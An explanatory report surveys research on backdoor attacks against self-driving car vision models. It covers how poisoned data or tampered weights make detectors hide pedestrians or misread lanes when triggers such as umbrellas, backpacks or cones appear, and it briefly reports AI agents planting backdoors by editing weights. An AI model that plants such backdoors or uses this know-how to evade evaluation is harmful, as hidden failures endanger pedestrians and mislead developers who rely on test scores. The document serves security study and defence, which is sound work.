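# Delayed backdoor failures in the vision systems of self-driving cars

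## How a vision model can hide a failure

A backdoor is a hidden response in a trained model that appears only under a condition an attacker chose. The condition is usually something in the input, called the trigger, such as an object or pattern in a camera image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Self-driving cars depend on vision models to detect pedestrians, vehicles and signs, and a car can drive many miles before it encounters a particular trigger. A delayed backdoor failure is a harmful backdoor response that first appears after a long period of correct operation. For example, a car might brake for pedestrians for months, then fail to brake for one because something in the scene matched the trigger.

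### From camera to brakes

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the vision part of an ADS into four stages. First, sensors record camera images, radar returns and lidar point clouds (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Software then cleans, synchronises and calibrates these data. Next, learned models and hand-written rules detect, classify and track objects and predict what they will do. The last stage exports a list of objects with their positions, velocities and labels. The planning software uses that list to work out a short path through free space, and the car converts the path into throttle, steering and brake commands.

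The object detector, which draws boxes around objects in an image and names them, matters most here. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, represents each detection as a box, a class label and a confidence score. Software normally discards boxes that score below a cutoff, so a pedestrian can be missed because the detector drew no box or because the box scored too low. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame into one moving person, and the planner brakes for that person. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on correct output from the one before it. Even a planner that works correctly will therefore drive through a spot where the object list shows nobody.

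Other sensors may catch an object that the camera model misses, depending on which sensors the car has and how its software combines them. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar on recent Teslas, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system. In late fusion, camera and lidar each produce their own detections. The software projects the lidar box into the image and pairs it with the camera box if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold (IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ). If the camera model misses a pedestrian, the lidar box stays unpaired, and engineers can treat that as a warning. Early fusion merges the data before either sensor has produced a detection, which leaves less to cross-check. Lidar models are also vulnerable, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists backdoor attacks on them.

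Developers are also merging some of the separate models in the chain. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) contrasts modular systems, which have a model or group of models for each function, with end-to-end systems, in which one model or group of models goes from sensor data to the driving decision. Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo has moved partway towards one. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it rejects separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights in favour of fewer, larger models, but keeps a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

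That layer is a safeguard against a bad plan, but it is less clear that it would help with a missing pedestrian. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the objects that the main model outputs help make the check possible, so if the main model dropped a person, the check might miss that person too. A backdoor could also sit later in the chain, as in *BadDreamer* (2026), which puts one in the model that forecasts how the scene will develop.

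### The stop-sign experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor in an image model, with road signs as one of its test cases. In its scenario, a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The customer holds back some test images and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target, a*. A malicious trainer wants the model to pass this check but also to give a different answer from an honestly trained model on any image with the trigger, which the check does not cover.

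The researchers used a standard object detector and 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They used data poisoning, which means altering training examples or their labels so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The model learned to label any stop sign with a certain small sticker as a speed limit sign. The researchers made three such models, each with a different sticker.

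| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Backdoored A | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored B | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored C | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The last column gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered test cases in which the model gives the response the attacker wanted. An attacker wants both to be high, and Gu and colleagues achieved this. But Model B's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, a drop mostly hidden in the overall average. A customer might have noticed it by comparing Model B with a model that had no backdoor, but customers who outsource training usually don't have one.

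More clean test images would not have helped reveal the backdoor. If one test image in 100,000 happened to contain the trigger, the backdoor would lower measured accuracy by about 0.0008 percentage points, based on model A's figures.

Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored model on Swedish traffic signs, and the backdoor survived in a weakened form. They replaced the model's final layers and kept the earlier ones, as a customer might after downloading it. The retrained model's accuracy on clean images was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from a clean one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model.

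*BadNets* offers little physical evidence, only one photograph of a stop sign near the researchers' office with a sticker on it, which the model labelled as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test involved no driving, and mislabelling a sign is quite different from failing to detect a pedestrian, which later experiments studied. *BadNets* did show that a model can score well on tests and still contain a planted failure.

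### Backdoors, adversarial examples and rare scenes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has crafted to make a model go wrong, and it can work even if nobody has tampered with the model. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) describes a recent case from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a printed sign reading "Proceed" got a driving model to go through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and with a miniature robotic car, and changing the sign's colours could determine whether it worked.

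The maker of an adversarial example has to find a weakness the model already has, whereas the maker of a backdoor picks a trigger and then trains the model to respond to it. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that, for this reason, triggers hold up better than adversarial examples under changes of viewpoint and lighting, and one trigger can work on any image. However, a backdoor attacker needs access to the data, the code or the model beforehand.

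The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls backdoor attacks the only kind of attack in the literature that needs control over both the training data and the test inputs. That seems right if someone has to bring the trigger to the roadside, but too strong if the trigger appears on roads without the attacker's help, because the attacker could then plant the backdoor and wait.

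An ordinary failure on a rare scene happens because the model was trained on few similar examples, not because of an attacker. Waymo's example of an extremely rare scene is a burning vehicle on a road with otherwise clear lanes. In principle, an investigator can distinguish such a failure from a backdoor by adding the suspected trigger to many different scenes, removing it, and checking whether the error appears and disappears with it. But this test requires the investigator to already suspect a particular trigger. NIST also cites work showing that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the training data. An investigator with only the model and its data may be unable to tell whether a strange association came from malice or chance.

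### Who could plant one

The training data is probably the most exposed point. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists public datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as possible sources of poisoned data, and notes that the volume of data makes it impractical to inspect every sample. A labelling contractor could change only the labels. An image supplier who does not control the labels has a harder job. NIST considers this kind of attack more realistic, but says it typically takes more poisoned samples. Crude poisoning is easy to notice because it lowers overall accuracy, so a backdoor attacker has to be more selective.

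The publisher of a pretrained model could also plant a backdoor. Developers often start from an existing model and apply fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a sound model, retrains it with a backdoor and redistributes it. Even a company that builds its own models may rely on several earlier ones. Waymo used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to train the part of its system that interprets unusual scenes, and it uses large "teacher" models to produce the smaller ones that run in the car. Nothing suggests that any of these carries a backdoor, but provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it, has to cover all of them.

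Insiders and intruders can alter the model directly, without tampering with its training data. To do so they need what Gupta and Passerone call privileged access, the ability to modify stored data, model parameters, software or configurations. An employee may have this access as part of the job, while an intruder in the training or update system has to steal it. The skill required is falling. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports that researchers got AI agents to alter open vision-language models this way without any training. Regular updates give an intruder more chances to tamper with the model, but they also give the company more chances to check it. Waymo, for example, describes a loop in which automated tools pick out driving events, label them and feed them into retraining, with simulation and a safety review before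 release.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through a shared software library. According to Gao and colleagues, an attacker who corrupts one doesn't need to see the victim's data or model, and could reach the largest number of victims.

### Why the failure may come late

Four different things can hold a backdoor back, and they call for different tests.

- The trigger is rare, or the attacker withholds it. The backdoor works from the first day, and nothing in the car has to change before it can do harm. *BadNets* has this form.
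- The backdoor works in only one configuration of the model. Some models contain many smaller ones, and the car's software picks among them to suit the time or computing power available. The VillainNet experiments hid a backdoor in one of these.
- A later change to the model enables it. The version that passes inspection does not respond even to the correct trigger, and then routine work, such as fine-tuning or compressing the model to fit the car's computer, wakes the response.
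- An internal count must be reached, say of frames or of trips. A detector that handles each image separately has nowhere to keep such a count, so the tracker or the surrounding software would have to hold it.

Bot Mutiny's *Michigan Technological University Researchers Demonstrate History-Based Backdoor Attacks on LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes the closest case to a backdoor triggered by a count. The backdoor is in a robot controller built on a language model, and its trigger is a rare sequence of the robot's own past movements, so no outside object has to appear. However, the trigger is a sequence of recent moves rather than a running total, and the controller was not a vision model.

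If a tester guessed the right trigger, showing it to the model on any day would expose a backdoor that needs only a rare object to activate it. In the other three cases, the same test could find nothing because the tester used the wrong configuration, or tested before the update or before the count was complete. Testing more triggers on the release version addresses only the rare-trigger case.

### The record of real incidents

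A search of public sources up to the end of November 2026 found no confirmed backdoor in a deployed vehicle. The search covered NIST's account of real poisoning attacks, research surveys of attacks on driving systems, company publications and press reports, but not manufacturers' internal investigations or confidential reports to regulators.

NIST lists several poisoning attacks that happened outside the laboratory. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone fed altered ransomware samples to the malware service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. All these systems kept learning from what the public sent them. The public can't send data directly to a pedestrian detector's training set, though a fleet that retrains on its own recordings also learns from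 whatever people put on the street. NIST considers poisoning generally difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process.

Gupta and Passerone list physical attacks such as altered signs, laser spoofing of lidar and patterned clothing, all of which act on the sensor inputs. They also mention two well-known crashes, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and an Uber test car's collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as examples of weak perception rather than attacks.

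I would put only modest weight on the empty record.

A backdoor whose trigger has never appeared leaves no incident to record. If the trigger did appear, the failure would look like an ordinary missed detection unless investigators had kept the exact model version and knew which inputs to test. Research has not made up for this lack of incident data. Khan and colleagues criticize the studies they reviewed for limited real-world testing and short evaluation periods, which are unlikely to catch a failure that takes months to appear.

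## Pedestrians missing from a detector's output

The backdoors in *BadNets* made the detector mislabel stop signs, but it still detected an object. A pedestrian mislabeled as a cyclist may be fairly safe, since a car should brake for both, but a pedestrian the detector misses is in more danger because the planner works from the list of detected objects. In 2022, researchers began to publish object-disappearance attacks, backdoors that remove an object from a detector's output when the trigger is in view.

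### BadDet's four attacks

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) described four effects a backdoor could have on an object detector. In object generation, the trigger makes the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person on an empty highway. Regional misclassification changes the class of an object next to the trigger, and global misclassification changes the class of every object in the image. Object disappearance makes the detector miss an object near the trigger.

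The researchers tested two standard detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies them, while YOLOv3 does both in one pass. They trained both on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled object classes, and chose "person" as the class to fake or hide. They then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean images from another collection, PASCAL VOC. They digitally pasted a small pattern into the images as the trigger, so the study did not test physical viewing distances or angles.

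| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before fine-tuning | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before fine-tuning | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| Object disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

The figures are attack success rates, and the "after" columns come from VOC test images, so the comparison is a little rough. Disappearance attacks succeeded less often than generation attacks. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that a model can detect a person who isn't there just by memorising the trigger, but to hide a real person it has to let the trigger cancel that person's visible features.

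Disappearance also survived fine-tuning much better than misclassification. Some classes look different in the two collections ("tv" in VOC includes computers and monitors), and Chan and colleagues think this broke the learned switch from one label to another. People look much the same in both. So if a company downloads a backdoored detector and retrains it on its own clean data, a backdoor that hides pedestrians seems more likely to remain than one that mislabels them.

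A pasted pattern could also hide people by covering them. To check, Chan and colleagues gave the same triggered images to detectors with no backdoor, which lost fewer than 5% of the people. The backdoored models' average confidence for people was normally above 0.75, but it was below 0.22 for those who vanished.

The attack did worse at hiding sheep, with a success rate of only 37%, which the researchers attributed to the small number of sheep in the data. An attacker trying to hide pedestrians would not face this shortage in a driving dataset.

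### Patches, shirts and hats

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, dropped the target class, so that the detector would miss any object bearing the trigger. They note that human annotators often forget to box an object, especially in crowded scenes, so a missing label in poisoned data looks like ordinary carelessness. Besides running digital tests, they printed the trigger, stuck it on scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The detector missed the marked objects in the examples they show, but they report no success rate, distance or angle for that test.

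Clothing was a more natural place for a trigger. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) credit Ma and colleagues with the first detector backdoor that used a real T-shirt, and give its range as 10 metres. The follow-up, *TransCAB* (2022), came with a public dataset of about 11,350 frames showing the T-shirt. It also argued that making a detector miss a person is harder than making it mislabel one, as researchers had already found with adversarial examples.

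*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes a shirt with a printed pattern that folded as the wearer moved. The researchers filmed it with a phone in a corridor and on a rooftop. In separate tests, the attack's success rate ranged from 58% to 90%, depending on how much of the training data they altered.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) added hats and brought the footage to about 11,800 annotated frames. The detector drew no box around a person who was near the garment. The backdoor entered the detector through outsourced data, outsourced training or a pretrained model.

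### How a person becomes background

A detector examines many candidate boxes in each image and scores each one for every object class. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box as background when all its class scores are low. The model therefore learns from examples what counts as background. Training raises the person score where an annotator has drawn a box around a person and lowers it where no box was drawn, even if the image plainly shows somebody there.

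Suppose the training data has boxes around everyone except people with a certain mark. The model can fit this data by recognising people as usual but lowering the score when the mark is present. The network still processes the marked person, but the score ends up below the cutoff.

Zhao and colleagues studied a backdoored YOLOv3 whose trigger was an umbrella held over a person's head. The network's person score was very low where that person stood. This effect appeared in a coarse output grid but not in a finer one, probably because each cell in the finer grid draws on too small an area of the image to include both the person and the umbrella.

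As with *BadNets*, the model's ordinary test scores barely change, mainly because test images rarely contain the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if the trigger's features are unrelated to those of ordinary objects, training can change the model's response to the trigger while barely affecting its other responses. That assumption fits an odd coloured patch better than it fits a backpack, which ordinary pedestrians also wear.

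The usual summary score, mean average precision (mAP), can also hide missing pedestrians when the trigger is present. It is the mean, over all classes, of average precision (AP), which measures how well a detector finds the real objects of one class without adding false ones. Chan and colleagues put the trigger on every person in the COCO test images and scored the backdoored Faster R-CNN against the true labels. AP for people fell from 56.8% on clean images to 11.2%, but mAP fell only from 36.9% to 36.1%. People are one of 80 classes, so a 45.6-point drop in their AP lowers mAP by only about 0.6 points.

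### Reading an attack success rate

In attacks that make objects disappear, the attack success rate is usually the share of marked objects that the detector fails to report. This rate can overstate the attack's effect, because detectors miss some people even without an attack.

Take an invented detector that misses 8% of unmarked pedestrians and 90% of marked ones. A paper would probably report 90% success. Out of 1,000 marked pedestrians the detector misses 900, but it would have missed about 80 of them without the mark. The trigger has therefore removed 820 of the 920 people the detector would otherwise have found, or 89%. In general, if m₀ is the miss rate for unmarked pedestrians and m₁ the rate for marked ones, the share that the trigger removes is

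(m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀),

assuming that the mark never helps the detector find someone and that the two groups are otherwise alike.

The correction is small for a good detector. But if a poor detector misses 60% of unmarked pedestrians, it finds only 400 of every 1,000 without the trigger. A 90% success rate then means that the trigger removed 300 of those 400, or 75%. If the detector misses 88% of unmarked pedestrians, the trigger does almost nothing, but the reported success rate could still be 90%.

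The mark may also cover part of the person, so a fair test needs a detector without the backdoor for comparison. Suppose that this detector misses 8% of unmarked pedestrians and 20% of marked ones. Then covering part of the person accounts for 12 of the 82 extra percentage points in the first example, and the backdoor accounts for the other 70.

A low ordinary miss rate also makes a backdoor easier to confirm once somebody suspects the right trigger. If a detector normally misses 8% of people, it will miss three in a row by chance about once in 2,000 tries. A backdoored detector shown the trigger will miss all three 73% of the time. The three have to be in separate scenes, because testing neighbouring video frames is nearly the same as repeating one test.

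Luo and colleagues also ran clean detectors on their triggered images. The clean Faster R-CNN's mAP fell only from 37.4% to 35.2%, while the backdoored one's fell from 36.9% to 10.6%, so the patch was not just covering objects. However, the fall in mAP doesn't measure how many objects vanished. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated this attack on Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images was below 4%, yet only 44% of the marked objects had disappeared. Much of the drop in mAP seems to have come from duplicate boxes, which still show the planner that a pedestrian is there, and from phantom boxes near the objects.

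### Backpacks and umbrellas

Two studies from 2025 used triggers that could appear on any street. In *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a black backpack that partly hides the pedestrian. They trained Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, a one-pass detector, on two street-scene datasets, KITTI and CityPersons. For the main tests, they added the backpack digitally. The backdoor made the two detectors miss an average of 75.1% of pedestrians with the backpack on KITTI and 97.1% on CityPersons.

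These are raw miss rates, and the CityPersons figure needs particular caution because the clean detectors reached an AP of only 26.8% and 23.6% on that dataset. AP can't be converted into a miss rate, but some of the 97.1% must be people whom the detectors would have missed without the backdoor.

Li and colleagues provide a better comparison for KITTI, where they also tested a Faster R-CNN without the backdoor on people with the pasted backpack. Its AP dropped from 42.5% to 32.6%, while the backdoored version's dropped from 42.2% to 13.0%. The backpack alone therefore lowered AP about a third as much as the backpack and backdoor together. A balloon worked better as a trigger than the backpack, and a paper bag and a suitcase worked somewhat worse.

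On clean KITTI images, the backdoor lowered RetinaNet's AP from 41.4% to 34.1%. Li and colleagues describe their backdoored models as nearly identical to honest ones on clean images, which is true of Faster R-CNN but not of RetinaNet. The attack also worked best on RetinaNet, at 83.5% on KITTI compared with 66.7% for Faster R-CNN. As with Model B in *BadNets*, a developer could have noticed the drop in AP by comparing the model with an honest one.

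The researchers also used an iPhone to photograph people with a real backpack, indoors and outdoors. The backdoored Faster R-CNN missed the person with the backpack at several distances, not given in metres. The attack also worked when the person had turned by 30° or 60°, but it failed at 90°. This part of the study consists of example photographs and does not measure how often a real backpack works. A pedestrian crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to the camera, at about 90°.

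In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is an arrangement of two objects, a person and an umbrella held overhead. The attacker changes only the labels, as a dishonest labelling contractor could. The researchers fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on COCO, then filmed real people with real umbrellas in nine videos.

In six of the videos, the person stayed under the umbrella throughout, in light that ranged from indoor lamps to strong sun. On average, the backdoor hid the person in 99.7% of frames for YOLOv3 and 98.8% for YOLOv8. It worked from 1 to 17 metres with the person facing the camera (98.3% and 96.4%), and through a full turn at 5.5 metres (100% and 96.5%). In the other three videos, where people moved the umbrella, the averages were 95.4% and 95.9%. On clean images, the backdoored models' mAP stayed within 0.3 points of the scores of models without the backdoor.

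This result is the strongest evidence so far that a real object can hide a person from a detector at different angles. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a model without the backdoor missed the same people in the same frames, but their videos provide a partial substitute. At 5.5 metres, the backdoored models missed the person in only 0.5% and 1.6% of frames when the umbrella was not in the trigger position. Those figures include ordinary misses, so ordinary misses can't explain the result at that distance. The figures are weaker evidence about a person 17 metres away.

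The sample is also small, with 17,100 video frames at 60 frames per second, or less than five minutes of footage. The camera was stationary, and 17 metres is a short distance on a road, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.2 seconds.

Everyday triggers are common on the street, so an attacker who wants a long delay would need something rarer. A car with the umbrella backdoor would probably start to miss people on the first rainy day. Ordinary test data may also contain the trigger. COCO has more than a thousand training images of people under umbrellas, and if its validation set has a similar mix, it contains dozens. An evaluator could have exposed this backdoor by measuring the miss rate for people with umbrellas separately, even without knowing that anyone had attacked the model. The same check might work for backpacks, though Li and colleagues do not show whether their backdoor responds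 to backpacks in general or mainly to the black one.

### From pasted triggers to real ones

Most of the high success rates come from triggers that researchers pasted into image files. A pasted patch has the same colours every time and sits neatly in place. A real patch fades, tilts and looks smaller from a distance, so a backdoor trained on pasted patches may not respond to it.

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this objection in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks against Object Detectors in the Physical World*. They used moving cars and drones to film traffic signs and vehicles that had physical triggers on them. According to Dunnett and colleagues' summary, backdoors learned from synthetic triggers generalised poorly to physical ones. Doan and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Morph, which adds images of real triggers to the training data.

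A trigger's size alone can greatly affect how often a backdoor works. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a misclassification backdoor in DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a pasted trigger 50 pixels wide. The backdoor succeeded 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time when they shrank the trigger to 10 pixels. A trigger on a distant pedestrian would look small at first and grow in the image as the car approached, so a backdoor like this might respond only at close range, if at all.

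Dunnett and colleagues aimed to build a more robust disappearance attack. In *BadDet+*, the attacker controls the training process as well as the data, a stronger assumption than in the backpack and umbrella studies. On COCO, with pasted triggers, the attack hid 97% to 98% of marked objects from the detectors Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DINO. One older attack hid 32% to 38% on the same three detectors, and another hid 98% on DINO but only 29% on FCOS.

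The clean scores did not all survive equally well. DINO's mAP fell from 50.4% to 44.4%, while the other two lost about a point.

The researchers used road signs for a physical test. They trained four detectors on a public traffic-sign dataset with pasted triggers, then ran them on Doan and colleagues' images of real signs with physical triggers. The last column shows the lowest rate among three rival attacks on the same images.

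| Detector | *BadDet+*, pasted trigger | *BadDet+*, physical trigger | Weakest rival attack, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 35.5% |

The objection is partly right, since every detector's failure rate fell by 12 to 35 points with physical triggers. But the remaining failure rates are still serious, and ordinary misses can't explain Faster R-CNN's. A Faster R-CNN with one of the rival backdoors missed only 0.5% of the same signs, so one without a backdoor would probably miss very few as well. The comparison is weaker evidence for YOLOv5, which missed more than a third of the signs even under the weakest rival attack.

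The tests used signs, not people. A sign is flat and rigid and mostly faces the traffic, so a trigger on a pedestrian's clothing would probably work less reliably. The published results don't break the rates down by distance or angle.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that changing the training data alone is an unreliable way to make objects disappear, but Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report high success from changing only data or labels. The triggers may explain part of the difference. Dunnett and colleagues used a small coloured square meant to hide objects of any class, whereas an umbrella over someone's head is large and had to hide only people. The older attack's success on DINO suggests that the type of detector matters too. Neither side has tested the other's trigger, so it would be unwise to assume that a dishonest data supplier without access to training is harmless.

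Detectors that use thermal infrared cameras are open to the same attack. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) describes triggers that depend on an object's temperature. These triggers succeeded up to 98.2% of the time on benchmark images, and the researchers also tested them in two real-world settings.

*DETOUR* addresses trigger position and viewing angle. Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from many sides and trained DETR on COCO images with those pictures pasted in at different places and sizes. The mug can hide a person from the detector without touching them. They compared this backdoor with a *BadNets*-style one trained with its trigger in one corner of the image.

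| Aim of the attack | Backdoor | Trigger in the usual corner | Average over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one class | *BadNets*-style | 99.6% | 9.7% |
| Hide one class | *DETOUR* | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Hide every object | *BadNets*-style | 96.7% | 16.2% |
| Hide every object | *DETOUR* | 97.7% | 90.6% |

The older backdoor mostly fails unless the trigger is in one particular corner of the image, so it looks as dangerous as *DETOUR*'s if testers only put the trigger there. *DETOUR*'s backdoor works with the trigger almost anywhere in the image. On images without the trigger, its model's mean average precision was only about one point below the 72.2% of a model without a backdoor, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

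Liu and colleagues report only digital evidence for their claim that the attack is practical for real-world cameras. They pasted photographs of the mug into the test images too, so the viewing angles are real, but they simulated distance by resizing the mug. The two sizes they report are 50 and 70 pixels, in images 640 pixels wide. With a 60° field of view, a mug 10 centimetres across would have to be about a metre from the camera to span 50 pixels.

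## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A self-driving car can still stop in time after missing a pedestrian in one camera frame, and it can hit a pedestrian it detected several seconds earlier. An Uber test car did the latter in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, killing a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Nobody had attacked the car, but the crash shows in unusual detail how perception errors lead to a collision, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to work out what its software did in the last six seconds.

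### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own ADS, which had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at night on a lit road with a 45 mph limit.

| Seconds before impact | Label and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | None |
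| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object; stationary or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle; stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Detects an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert, starts a gradual slowdown |
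| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The software tracked her from the first detection until the impact, but each time her label changed, it discarded her previous positions and so treated her as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would move along the lane like other traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

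The wrong label mattered because the software used it to predict where she would go. In a car with that design, a backdoor that kept changing her label could have been enough to cause a wrong manoeuvre, even if the system still detected her.

Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. By a rough calculation, at the car's speed it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds or so before impact to stop short of the pedestrian within those limits. By then the software had been tracking her for 3.5 seconds. It detected an emergency too late to avoid her within the limits, and then held back braking for a second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact.

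The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

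Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Afterwards, Uber kept Volvo's braking system on, removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Much of the fix was therefore in how the car used its detections.

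### How many frames a car can afford to miss

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that can brake at 7 m/s² needs v²/2a, or about 14 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian first becomes visible 40 metres ahead, the car can travel for another 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, before it has to brake. A detector that processes 10 frames a second can miss her in about 19 frames in a row and the car will still stop in time, so one missed frame is not enough to cause a crash.

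Beyond that point, the outcome gets worse quickly.

| Consecutive frames missed from 40 metres | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 18 | None, the car stops about a metre short |
| 20 | 17 km/h |
| 22 | 28 km/h |
| 25 | 39 km/h |
| 29 | 50 km/h |

The example ignores the time that the software and brakes take to respond. A half-second delay would use up five of the 19 frames. Higher speed reduces the margin even more. At 71 km/h, the speed of the car in Tempe, the stopping distance is 28 metres and the margin falls to six frames.

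Attack success rates usually count images or frames, so they don't directly measure the chance of a crash. Suppose a backdoor hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. The chance that it hides her in 19 frames in a row is only 14%, so a car that brakes after a single detection will usually stop. But trackers often ignore isolated detections, because many of them are false. If the tracker requires three detections in a row before it reports a person, the backdoor will keep her off the object list for all 19 frames about 98% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and misses tend to cluster, so long runs of misses are more likely than the 14% suggests.

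Whether a missed detection leads to a wrong manoeuvre also depends on distance. Zhao and colleagues tested their umbrella backdoor only up to 17 metres. At 50 km/h, a car has to start braking at 14 metres. If the backdoor worked only within 17 metres, the car would get about 16 clear frames of the pedestrian before she disappeared from its detections, enough for most trackers to establish that she was there. The tests do not show whether the umbrella works at 30 or 40 metres, where it would do the most harm.

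### Steering a vehicle off the road

A lane-detection error can take effect sooner, because the car may be steering by the lane lines continuously. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training data of four lane-detection models of different types, using traffic cones as the trigger. They measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lanes.

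On 50 test images with the trigger, the models without a backdoor were wrong by 0.8° to 3.1° on average, and the backdoored ones by 18.5° to 25.7°. On clean images, the two groups performed almost identically. An error of 23° would take a car about 4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane, over 10 metres of travel.

In a second version of the attack, the raw images and labels looked correct, and the mismatch appeared only when the training software resized the images. A developer who inspects only the raw data could miss this, so reviewers should also inspect the images as the model receives them.

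The researchers then tested the models on real roads in two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle. The smaller vehicle's lane model misidentified a right turn as a left turn, so the vehicle steered left and hit roadside trees.

This was a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the camera records next. In an open-loop test, the model processes recorded data, so its output doesn't affect the next frame. The crash is good evidence that a lane-detection backdoor can drive a vehicle off the road. It is weak evidence of how often that would happen, since Han and colleagues report no success rate over repeated drives.

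The effect of a wrong lane detection also depends on what else the car uses to steer. Uber's car in Tempe constantly compared its lidar readings with a detailed map to check its position. Software could use such a map to reject a detected lane that leads into the trees, but a car that relies only on a camera lane model has no map to check against.

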